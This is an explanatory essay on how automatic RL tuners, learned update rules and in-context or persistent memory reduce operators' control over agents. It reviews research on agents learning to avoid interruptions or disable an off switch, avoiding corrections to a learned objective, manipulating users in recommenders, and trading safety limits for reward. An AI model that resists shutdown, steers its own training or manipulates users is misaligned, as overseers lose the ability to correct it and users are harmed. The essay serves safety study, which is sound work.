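The bandit also explores by picking a policy at random half the time during training, so each of the 32 policies runs in at least about 1.6% of episodes, however badly it performs. The bandit would keep returning to a dangerous policy unless the operator removed that policy from the list.

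Epsilon is harder to tune by meta-gradients, because it affects which experience the agent collects and usually doesn't appear in the formula for the update. In 2021, Sebastian Flennerhag and colleagues at DeepMind introduced bootstrapped meta-gradients. This method trains the agent for some further steps, treats the result as a target, and adjusts the settings so that the earlier agent would have ended up closer to it. The team used it to learn epsilon for a small Q-learning agent.

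### Update rules with no exploration setting

All these designs keep the settings as separate numbers, which an operator can at least read. DiscoRL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, learns much of the update rule itself. A neural network takes part of an agent's experience as input and produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent's weights are then adjusted to bring its policy and predictions closer to those targets. The researchers trained this network with meta-gradients, using the rewards of many agents in many environments. On Atari games, the resulting rule outperformed rules designed by people.

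Such a rule needs no entropy coefficient. It can keep an agent exploring by producing targets that spread probability over several actions, or reduce exploration by producing narrower targets. The operator may still set a learning rate that controls how quickly the agent moves towards the targets, but the targets also determine how much the agent changes.

Even update rules designed by people can contain a hidden learning-rate schedule. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) give the example of Adagrad, an optimiser that divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. If the gradient is always 1, the step after 10,000 updates is a hundredth of the learning rate displayed to the operator. Wu and colleagues warn that a learned algorithm could contain a similar schedule. The operator can discover it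 only by watching how agents behave under the algorithm. The schedule would be even harder to discover if a language model chose its own updates, because the rule could change depending on what the model had learned.

### Learning rates that fall too soon

A meta-gradient method has to repeat part of the training to evaluate each change in a setting, so in practice it can measure the change's effects only over a short stretch of training. Wu and colleagues show that this drives learning rates much too low, an effect they call short-horizon bias.

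It arises when gradients are noisy and the loss is much steeper in some directions than others, as is usual in neural networks. In steep directions, noise makes the weights bounce from side to side, and lowering the learning rate quickly reduces the loss by damping this bouncing. But it also slows progress in the shallow directions. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, a learning rate of 1 covers 92% of the distance to the best value in 250 updates, while a rate of 0.01 covers only 2.5%. If a method chooses the learning rate based on the loss one update later, its choice reflects nearly all of the benefit of the lower rate and almost none of the slowdown.

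Wu and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 1,000 dimensions. The best schedule they found for 250 updates kept the learning rate high for the first 50, then lowered it, and reached a loss of 4.25. Choosing the best rate one update at a time gave a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from a well-chosen constant rate. Without the noise, the two approaches gave the same results.

They then tuned the learning rate schedule of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After 20,000 updates, training loss was more than 1,000 times higher with the schedule that was best over the first 100 updates than with the schedule designed for all 20,000. When the outer loop tuned the learning rate during training with a horizon of five updates, it quickly cut the rate to a very small value, whatever the starting point.

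A more powerful tuner would not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues noticed in early tests that weak tuners sometimes got stuck at good settings by accident, and warn that improving such a tuner would make training worse. A fix has to change what the tuner measures, or reduce the noise or the differences in curvature.

When a tuner lowers the learning rate, it delays corrections just as a manual cut would, even if the change looks cautious. Raising the rate by hand will not help for long while the tuner is running, because the tuner will lower it again.

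Population-based training has a related weakness, since it discards agents that are behind when they are compared. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that this can hurt later performance and leave the final networks worse than those from a good hand-tuned schedule. In Jaderberg and colleagues' translation experiment, however, the algorithm slightly outperformed a heavily hand-tuned schedule, with a test score of 22.65 against 22.30. The schedule it found was very similar to the hand-tuned one, with a learning rate that started low, jumped a thousandfold and then declined.

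### Harm that the outer score leaves out

Most of these tuners optimize only for reward. Suppose a warehouse robot averages 100 points per episode with one entropy coefficient and breaks something in one episode out of 1,000. With a higher coefficient, it averages 103 points and breaks something in ten episodes out of 1,000. If the score ignores breakages, the tuner will select the higher coefficient. If each breakage subtracts 500 points, the averages become 99.5 and 98, and the tuner will select the lower coefficient.

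Adding the penalty works only if the tuner's data include the breakages. At ten breakages per 1,000 episodes, a comparison over ten episodes, like the one Jaderberg and colleagues used, has a 90% chance of containing none. The more reckless agent will then usually win the comparison, and the others will copy its settings. But population-based training can select agents on any measurement, so the operator could compare them over many more episodes or run a separate safety test before letting others copy an agent's settings.

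A tuner can also destabilise learning. When it changes the discount factor, the agent's value estimates become outdated because they still predict rewards under the old one. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agent the current settings as an extra input. Without that input, the median score was 183%, below the 212% of an agent with no tuner.

Zahavy and colleagues tuned two numbers that must be in a particular order of size for a proof that the value estimates converge. When they let the outer loop break this condition, it did so about 9% of the time, usually by less than 1%. Wu and colleagues saw a more serious failure when they tried to fix short-horizon bias by using the same batch of data for every step of the lookahead. This removed the noise from the tuner's forecasts but not from the training itself, and the tuner raised the learning rate until training became unstable.

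The operator may struggle to notice such trouble from the settings alone. The settings in Zahavy and colleagues' experiments rose and fell in patterns that they say nobody could have designed by hand. They also caution that these movements aren't evidence that each adjustment helped. Under population-based training, the record of a single agent can be misleading, because its current weights may have come from another agent a few million steps ago. To find out which learning rates produced the final agent, the operator has to trace its ancestry through the population.

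### A tuner for the safety limit

Operators could try to solve the problem of missing harms by including safety in the outer loop. Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024) did this in *Meta SAC-Lag*, but they also let the algorithm adjust the safety limit. They argue that existing methods are hard to use on real machines because finding a suitable limit takes repeated trials, each of which may cause damage.

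The agent estimates both its future reward and its risk of failure, such as a collision. The risk is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later failures. Its discount factor is 0.6, so a failure that is certain to happen five steps away counts as a risk of only about 0.08. As in other constrained methods, a multiplier sets the penalty for risk. The multiplier rises while the estimated risk is above the limit and falls while it is below.

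If the estimated risk is 0.3, a limit of 0.2 raises the multiplier and a limit of 0.5 lowers it. Raising the limit can therefore make the pressure to be safe shrink instead of grow, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

Each round of training has four steps. The algorithm updates the multiplier, then the policy, then the limit and finally the entropy coefficient. It adjusts the limit by meta-gradients, using this objective:

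limit objective = multiplier × estimated risk − estimated reward

The entropy coefficient has a different objective, which increases with estimated reward and penalises risk above the limit. Exploration therefore depends on safety as well as performance, which is an improvement on tuners that use only reward.

The limit is harder to understand. Honari and colleagues write that it should change to improve the agent's overall performance, but also that its objective works against the policy's to capture the worst case, so an operator can't easily tell whether the limit will rise or fall. The limit also starts at 1, the highest possible risk, so at first it rules out nothing.

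Honari and colleagues compared their method with one that used a fixed limit they had tuned for each task. They measured violations as failures per episode during training, and every episode ended at the first failure.

| Simulated task | Reward, fixed limit | Reward, tuned limit | Violations, fixed limit | Violations, tuned limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 956 | 813 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
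| Closing a drawer | 2.2 | 63.1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Driving in a circle | 11.7 | 13.8 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Moving a box without toppling it | −6.6 | 7.5 | 0.66 | 0.004 |
| Turning an egg in a robot hand | 129 | 115 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The tuned limit nearly halved average violations across the five tasks, from 0.42 to 0.22 per episode. The result for the box was impressive, but the car earned 18% more reward while tripling its violations, and the humanoid did worse on both measures. An operator who had to keep the car's collisions low would have been better off with the fixed limit.

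The researchers also trained a real robot arm to pour coffee, counting collisions and spills as failures. It did about as well as versions trained in simulation, and nobody had to search for a suitable limit first. This is evidence that such tuning can work outside a simulator, on a task where most mistakes do little harm.

People still defined what counted as a failure, chose the discount of 0.6 and set the multiplier's starting value, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 depending on the task. But the method set the acceptable level of risk, which is the choice an operator has most reason to keep. A hospital's tolerance for dropped vials depends on what is in them, and the agent's estimates of reward and risk may not reflect that. A safer design would let the algorithm adjust the multiplier and the entropy coefficient while a person fixed the highest permitted limit on risk.

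### Where the operator's control goes

Each of these designs takes some numbers away from the operator and leaves or creates others:

| Design | What the algorithm adjusts | What it responds to | What the operator still sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic | Entropy coefficient | Gap between entropy and target | Target entropy |
| Xu and colleagues' meta-gradients | Discount and λ | Reward on fresh experience | Outer discount, learning rate, entropy coefficient |
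| Zahavy and colleagues' self-tuning agent | Up to 21 settings | A fixed outer loss | Outer loss, maximum weights, learning rate |
| Population-based training | Learning rate, entropy coefficient and others | Recent scores | Score, starting ranges, size of changes |
| Agent57 | Choice among 32 policies | Game score per episode | List of policies, epsilon |
| Meta SAC-Lag | Safety limit and entropy coefficient | Estimated reward and risk | Definition of failure, starting multiplier |

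The operator therefore mostly keeps control, but through different settings, some of which are better than the old ones. A target entropy is more useful than a coefficient because it describes the agent's behaviour directly and keeps its meaning when the rewards change. A maximum value or a fixed list of policies gives stronger control still, because the outer loop can't go beyond it even when doing so would improve the score. Zahavy and colleagues' cap of 0.01 on the entropy coefficient is one such limit. Population-based training has no cap unless the operator adds one, and ten increases in a row would multiply a learning rate by about six.

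Changing the outer score gives the operator the widest but least predictable influence, because it can affect every tuned setting at once and the operator can't calculate the result beforehand. Xu and colleagues' agents changed considerably when the discount in the outer score moved by only 0.005. The operator loses the most control when the score omits something important and the settings have no limits, because the tuner can then sacrifice safety for reward.

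Operators can also keep the ability to switch the tuner off. Freezing the settings stops the outer loop from cancelling a manual change, so the operator can raise the learning rate for a correction and rely on it staying there. Freezing works less well under a learned update rule, where the operator may have to replace the whole rule. It also leaves the agent with values that the tuner set for one stage of training, and in Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments, agents with fixed settings of this kind learned less well. An operator who freezes the tuner for long will have to adjust the settings by hand.

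## When an agent gains a reason to influence its training

Besides picking poor settings, a tuner that keeps running can favour agents whose actions increase reward only after further training, which ordinary training doesn't do. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point in one episode and gains 5 more in the next because its action led someone to change its learning rate. Policy gradient training scores each episode's actions by that episode's reward alone, so the first update makes the sacrifice less likely, while the 5 points reinforce whatever the agent did in the second episode.

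*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives two conditions under which a content recommender has an incentive to control its users' opinions. Its choices must influence those opinions, and the opinions must influence its objective. The same conditions apply to an agent's learning rate. An agent's behaviour often influences its future learning rate, since people and tuners adjust the rate after looking at the agent's results. But if the rate stays fixed during each episode and the objective counts only that episode's reward, the future rate doesn't influence the objective, so the agent has no incentive to control it.

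Some common design choices give an agent a reason to influence its training. The operator might let settings change in the middle of an episode, or run episodes so long that later updates fall within them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), the recommender has a reason to manipulate users' opinions because its objective is long-term engagement. An outer loop that keeps the policies that score well after several more updates can have a similar effect.

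Even without these changes, episodic training gives an agent no reward for influencing later training, but discourages such influence only when it lowers the agent's reward in the current episode. A model that had somehow learned a longer-term goal could still act on it, for instance by deliberately under-exploring.

### Two tests for short-sighted learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports two tests of whether an outer loop can make a short-sighted learner accept a small loss now for a larger gain at the next step. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner wouldn't pick it up even with unlimited training.

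In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have an average of zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. One that always predicts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an average squared error of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25. The second learner gets a lower error by making its own task easier, which the researchers didn't want.

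The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. Always cooperating therefore averages a reward of 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only the current reward and defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

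Learners without an outer loop almost never failed either test. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones, and used it to tune the learning rate. They scored each agent only by its result on the last step before each round of copying. With large populations, agents often failed. The prisoner's dilemma experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying.

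Agents failed even when the outer loop copied them after every step, so the failure didn't depend on measuring anything over a longer period. An example that Krueger and colleagues begin to work through helps explain this. Five agents all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the algorithm copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector plays against its own earlier defection and earns −0.5, while the copy earns 0.5. One step later both earn −0.5, and the algorithm begins to replace them with cooperators. An agent that is cooperating now has probably cooperated before, so its current score already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

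A longer horizon can also cause failure. In another experiment, the outer loop used policy gradients to adjust the agent's weights to maximize total reward over an interval. Agents learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step. Cooperating on the first step lowers reward by 0.5 on that step and raises it by 1 on the next, which a one-step interval leaves out.

### A failure without an outer loop

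Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning on the prisoner's dilemma with no outer loop, a discount factor of zero and an epsilon of 0.1. Of 30 agents, 10 failed the test by learning to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

The agent couldn't see its previous move, so it kept one average rating for cooperating and one for defecting. It made its preferred move 95% of the time. After a long run of defection, defecting averages 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.45 and cooperating averages −0.95, so the agent keeps defecting. But after a run of cooperation, cooperating averages −0.05. An occasional defection then earns 0.5 and raises the rating for defecting, but once the agent prefers to defect, it starts earning −0.5 and the rating falls again. In the runs that failed, both ratings stayed close to −0.07.

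The exploration rate determines how likely each move is to match the previous one. At an epsilon of 1, the previous move would be equally likely to be either one. Defecting would then earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would rate defecting higher.

However, the researchers produced this failure only by setting the starting move to "cooperate" and giving the agent one artificial memory of defecting and earning −0.5. Without that preparation, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary Q-learning often fails in this way.

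### A recommender that changes its users

The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network learned to predict what each user would click. By design, showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times. The outer loop selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps.

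With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests drifted sooner, faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually dominated. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the extra drift. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training changed their users more than equally accurate recommenders without it, though below 60% they changed them less.

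Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive benefits. Population-based training compares learners with each other, so helping another learner is a disadvantage.

In the first two tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was a population of ten agents with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender test, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. The copies of the environment had diverged, so a policy that suited one group of users might not suit the next.

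Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the swapping experiment with 100 random seeds. Swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift, so an operator who had stopped the experiment early would have thought swapping worked. Later, it improved accuracy and led to more drift than leaving the recommenders in place.

### Removing the reward for influence

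Farquhar and colleagues instead changed the outer loop to score each recommender as if users' interests had stayed at their starting values, or had developed as they would have under random recommendations. A recommender then gets no higher score for making its users more predictable. The change reduced the final drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

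Some drift remained because showing people articles changed their interests regardless of the recommender's objective. Even random recommendations had this effect. Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if the agent is unlikely to cause the same harm by accident.

Exploration can cause such accidents. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10. If the designer scores each action as though the person were still on the path, the agent has no reason to push. But with three actions to choose from and an exploration rate (epsilon) of 0.1, it still randomly pushes the person on about 3% of its turns at that spot, and then takes the cleared path.

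The method also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the agent's influence. Experiments alone can't determine this when effects build up over several steps, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a related doubt about using causal diagrams to check for incentives. Two recommenders can look alike in such a diagram, but whether one adapts to its influence on users may depend on how its designers obtained their model of those users.

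### Copying weights and tuning settings

The results from population-based training may not apply to tuners that adjust only settings. In the first two tests, the outer loop copied weights and tuned the learning rate, and in the recommender it only copied weights. The policy gradient outer loop also changed weights. Krueger and colleagues point out that copying weights gives population-based training unusual power, because it can select directly for weights that produce the unwanted behaviour.

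A tuner that controls only the learning rate can't copy a cooperative policy into other agents, but it might still preserve one. In the prisoner's dilemma, every ordinary update tends to push the agent towards defecting. An agent that started out cooperating would keep its higher score for longer at a learning rate near zero, so a tuner that compared scores over a long enough period might select that rate. This effect would be weaker than the one Krueger and colleagues found, and they didn't test for it. Their experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about methods such as Soft Actor-Critic's entropy rule or meta-gradients.

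Later work hasn't closed this gap. Farquhar and colleagues compared remedies rather than retesting whether population-based training was the cause. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that, under broad conditions, two copies of a Q-learner will learn to cooperate. This result is related but isn't a replication, because their agents learn a strategy that responds to the previous round, which Krueger and colleagues' agent couldn't see. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* adapts the dilemma to language models, but it tests the models' own behaviour, not tuners.

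An operator can compare three groups of agents: one trained with the full outer loop, one with only the settings tuned, and one with everything fixed. If only the first group starts to sacrifice current reward for later gains, copying weights is the likely cause.

### Learning to ignore interruptions

An operator's interventions can also give an agent a reason to change its behaviour. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, going out yields an average reward of only about 0.5, so it learns to stay inside. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it.

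Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy:

chance of an action = θ × I × chance under the interruption policy + (1 − θ × I) × chance under the agent's own policy

Here, I is 1 when there is a reason to interrupt the agent, such as a signal from the operator, and 0 when there is none, though it can also lie in between. The probability that the interruption takes effect is θ, so when θ is 0.9, about one signal in ten has no effect.

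An agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule, there is a schedule for raising θ towards 1 under which the agent's own policy approaches the policy that would be best if interruptions stopped. Such an agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Q-learning qualifies because it is off-policy, so it would ignore the shutdowns and value the trip outside at 1. Sarsa's update uses the action that actually comes next, even a forced one, so it would value the trip at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe-Sarsa, a small change that makes the update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy when an interruption forces the actual one.

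### How interruptions limit exploration

If interruptions always take effect in some situation, the agent can never find out what its other actions do there. The proof for Q-learning therefore requires the agent to try every action infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its own choices gradually become greedy. Orseau and Armstrong show that these schedules are enough, where n is the number of visits to a state:

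epsilon = c ÷ √n

θ = 1 − c′ ÷ √n

Both constants can be anything above 0 and up to 1. If both are 1, epsilon is 10% by the 100th visit and a call for interruption fails 10% of the time, and both figures fall to 1% by the 10,000th visit. If the agent faces an interruption on every visit, it makes a free random choice with probability epsilon × (1 − θ), or 1 ÷ n. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, as it does for an epsilon of 1/t. If the operator cut epsilon faster, to 1 ÷ n, the agent could expect only about 2.6 free random choices in that state, however long it ran.

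An operator who wants this guarantee therefore can't both make interruptions fully reliable and end exploration as early as they like. A smaller c′ makes interruptions more reliable. At 0.01, a call fails at most 1% of the time from the first visit, but the agent gets a hundredth as many free random choices in states where interruptions occur.

This trade-off makes sense when a robot only risks getting wet, but not when it could fall off a cliff. Like the convergence proof for Sarsa, this proof assumes that every action is reversible, so it doesn't cover the accidents for which an operator most needs a stop button. Where such accidents are possible, the operator should keep θ at 1, even though the agent then won't learn about its other actions.

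### A test with an off switch

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two neural network agents on a version of the problem. Each agent had to cross a square where it had a 50% chance of getting stuck until the end of the episode. It could prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, didn't, as the theory predicts. But Rainbow behaved this way only after the researchers changed its code so that it learned from the action it was forced to take, not the one it had proposed.

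The same indifference was a weakness in another test, in which an agent could drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky earned 5 points and the gold 50, but drinking raised the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it moved mostly at random and took much longer to reach the gold. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's update learned to avoid the whisky. The Q-learning version drank it, because it rated each move as if it would act perfectly from then on.

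A Q-learning agent therefore has no reason to resist when an operator raises epsilon in the middle of an episode, but a Sarsa agent could learn to avoid places where the operator tends to do so. The distinction is less clear in practice, because many Q-learning agents learn from several steps they actually took at a time. Leike and colleagues had to turn this off, because with three-step updates the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky too.

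### Agents that expect the interruption

The theorem for Q-learning covers agents that have a finite number of states and run indefinitely. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible as easily as Q-learning. This is a large gap because language model developers commonly use policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, which search for a policy directly.

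An agent that models its operator is harder to control because it can plan around interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a policy that is optimal given the interruptions is not, in general, safely interruptible. In their example, the best route is worth 2 without interruptions and a slightly worse one is worth 1.8. If interruptions on the best route take effect at least half the time, its value falls to 1.75 or less, so an agent that plans for them takes the other route and the operator never gets to interrupt it.

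Intelligence alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption, though. Orseau and Armstrong also describe an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. It plans as if nobody will interrupt it, and it meets a weaker version of their definition. But in their proof, interruptions become reliable only slowly, and after a million steps an attempt to interrupt the agent would still fail about 7% of the time.

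These results don't extend to a model that has learned from other sources what its operator wants and when a shutdown is likely, and that has a goal the shutdown would frustrate. They also cover only interventions that replace the agent's actions. An agent could be indifferent to a stop button and still have a reason to prevent changes to its weights, learning rate or reward.

### Steering what the agent learns to want

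*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective from people while already pursuing it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, so the child benefits from hearing "banker".

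A learning process is "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change the objective it should expect to end up with. It is "uninfluenceable" if the objective depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. Some processes are neither. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent should try to win a chess game as White or as Black, and the agent can reverse its objective before the toss. Each objective still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

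Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with Q-learning on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. They also trained a "counterfactual" agent, whose objective was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | True reward, standard agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
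|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, even odds | Ask the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, even odds | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent wasted several steps getting an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided asking because any answer would have replaced an uncertain objective with a less rewarding one. An agent could avoid a correction for the same reason.

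The counterfactual method works because the agent can't change what would have happened without it. Armstrong and colleagues compare the method to telling an agent to maximise whatever people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but the forgery doesn't change the objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another approach, in which the agent treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed objective they intended, so tampering with the feedback can't change that objective.

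These solutions conflict with an operator's wish to make changes during a run. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make it uninfluenceable, designers have to specify in advance what counts as a genuine answer, including the meaning of basic terms such as "asking" and "parent". An operator who expects to find mistakes in that specification needs to keep the power to change it, and then needs another way to prevent the agent from influencing the change, such as leaving the effects of later updates out of its objective.

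## Learning that the operator's settings do not reach

Freezing an agent's weights stops the updates that the agent might have a reason to influence, but some agents keep learning. Even with epsilon and the learning rate both at zero, they test their options, notice what works and change their behaviour, because they learned how to do this in training.

### Exploration in a frozen network

RL², a method that Yan Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a recurrent network on many tasks. At each step, the network receives its latest observation, its previous action, the reward for that action and a signal if an episode has just ended. It keeps its memory through several episodes of one task and clears it before the next task. Training maximizes the total reward over all the episodes of a task, so the network can gain by using the first episode to find out how the task works.

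Suppose an agent plays a game with two buttons, where one gives 1 point per press and the other gives 0. Which button gives the point is chosen at random at the start of each ten-press game. The best strategy is to press either button, then stay with it if it gives a point and switch if it doesn't, which scores 9.5 points per game on average. A trained network can do this with frozen weights and no random actions. If the operator wiped the network's memory after every press, the network would press the same button all ten times and average 5 points.

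Such a network needs no exploration rate (epsilon). How much it explores depends on how many steps of reward counted in training. Suppose one button always pays 0.6, and another is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time. For a single press, the known button is better, paying 0.6 against an average of 0.5. Over ten presses, trying the unknown button first and then keeping the better one averages 7.7 in total, against 6 for never trying it. A network trained on ten-press games therefore learns to explore, while one trained on single presses learns not to. Changing epsilon afterwards won't turn one network into the other.

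Training also determines how quickly the network adapts to rewards. If the good button gives a reward 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, a single reward should raise the network's estimate that the button it pressed is the good one from 50% to 90%. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the same reward should raise it only to 60%. This speed is a kind of learning rate, but it is spread through the weights and doesn't appear in any settings file.

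In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind extended the idea to transformers, the networks behind most language models. They recorded other agents' training from first attempts to skilled play, and trained a transformer to predict each next action. The transformer then got better at new tasks as its input filled with its own attempts, even though its weights were frozen. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

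Ordinary language models also learn from what they read. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe in-context learning as the only way a language model adapts after release. They compare the model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new long-term ones. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, takes in new information immediately, while the feedforward layers that store knowledge from pretraining don't change. A model with a learning rate of zero can therefore be very plastic within a conversation, even though it stays fixed from one conversation to the next.

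The operator still controls the outer training and can clear the context, but clearing it removes the user's instructions along with everything the model has learned from it. Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor substitute because it reduces only random variation. A network that has learned to test an unknown button will still press it at a temperature near zero. Safety tests need long inputs as well as short ones, because testers can learn little from a short input about how the model behaves once it has adapted.

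### Notes that outlast a session

An agent can avoid this amnesia by writing things down. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, reads a file of notes called CLAUDE.md when it starts work, and other agents search a database of past sessions. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan lists rewritable text memories among developers' current stopgaps and considers them much less rich than the brain's ways of storing and retrieving memories.

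A note based on one observation can permanently change the behaviour of every agent that reads it, whereas a single training example at a low learning rate would hardly change any. For example, a coding agent might see a payments test fail at random and write "ignore failures in the payments tests". If a real bug makes the same test fail a month later, a new session will read the note and ignore the failure, and so will every other agent that shares the file.

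The operator has better control over notes than over any other kind of lasting memory. People can read a note, correct it, delete it or make the file read-only, and a version history shows which session added it. The main problem is volume, since 50 agents that each add 20 notes a day leave someone with 1,000 to check. Deleting a note also does not remove copies the agent has made elsewhere or code it wrote while following the note. If the developer later trains on logs of the sessions where the agent followed the note, what it learned from the note may end up in the weights as well.

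### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave language models a memory whose weights keep changing during use. The memory is a small neural network inside the larger one, and it learns as follows:

1. The model turns each incoming token into a key and a value, which work like a label and the content to file under it.
2. The memory tries to produce the value from the key. Its loss is the squared error.
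3. The gradient of this loss measures how surprising the token is. A large gradient means that the token doesn't fit what the memory has stored.
4. The model adds this surprise to a fading record of recent surprise, so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event.
5. The model shrinks the old memory slightly and adds the updated record.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

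new surprise = momentum × old surprise − step size × gradient

new memory = (1 − forgetting) × old memory + new surprise

For example, a memory might start with a single weight of 0 and receive a key of 1 and a value of 1. The gradient is −2, so a step size of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.2. If the same pair appears again and the momentum is 0.5, the gradient is −1.6 and the new surprise is 0.26. The weight rises to 0.46 with no forgetting, or to 0.36 if forgetting is 0.5.

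This is gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, which developers also use in ordinary training. Unusually, the model recalculates the step size, momentum and forgetting for every token, from its own representation of that token. It can drop the momentum to zero when the subject changes, or raise forgetting to nearly 1 to clear old material. Behrouz and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0004 for the outer training, but that number does not directly affect the step size during use. Whoever writes the text the model reads has some influence over how fast its memory changes.

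The outer training fixes the formulas that turn a token into a key, a value and the three settings, as well as a separate set of weights that hold knowledge about the task. As with meta-gradients, an outer loop shapes how an inner loop learns, but here the inner loop keeps running after release. Because the model calculates the step size as an explicit number, an operator who runs the software could record it, cap it or set it to zero. Setting it to zero would stop the memory from learning anything new, but the model might then work badly because it never trained that way.

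Resetting the memory is safer. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on a related design, notes that typically no learning carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared, so it prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training". The reset has to include the record of surprise. If an operator returned the weight in the example from 0.46 to 0 but left the surprise at 0.26, the next token would raise the weight to 0.13 even if that token contained nothing new.

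A context can also last for weeks. Titans models handled contexts of more than 2 million tokens, so an agent that reads 100,000 tokens a day could run for about 20 days without a reset.

The published models were small, with 170 million to 760 million parameters. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the results were hard to reproduce because code was missing and design choices were under-specified. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check how well a cap or a reset would work. *Decision Titan* (2026) extends the design to reinforcement learning agents that learn from recorded experience.

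### Learning rates that the model rewrites

In Titans, the same input to the memory always produces the same step size. *Nested Learning*, a later Google paper by Behrouz and colleagues, describes self-modifying Titans, in which separate memories produce the keys, the values, the learning rate and the amount of forgetting. These memories all keep learning during use, and each generates its own training targets. The same sentence may therefore lead to a small update at the start of a document and a large one at the end. To predict the learning rate, an operator would need to know everything the model has read since its last reset.

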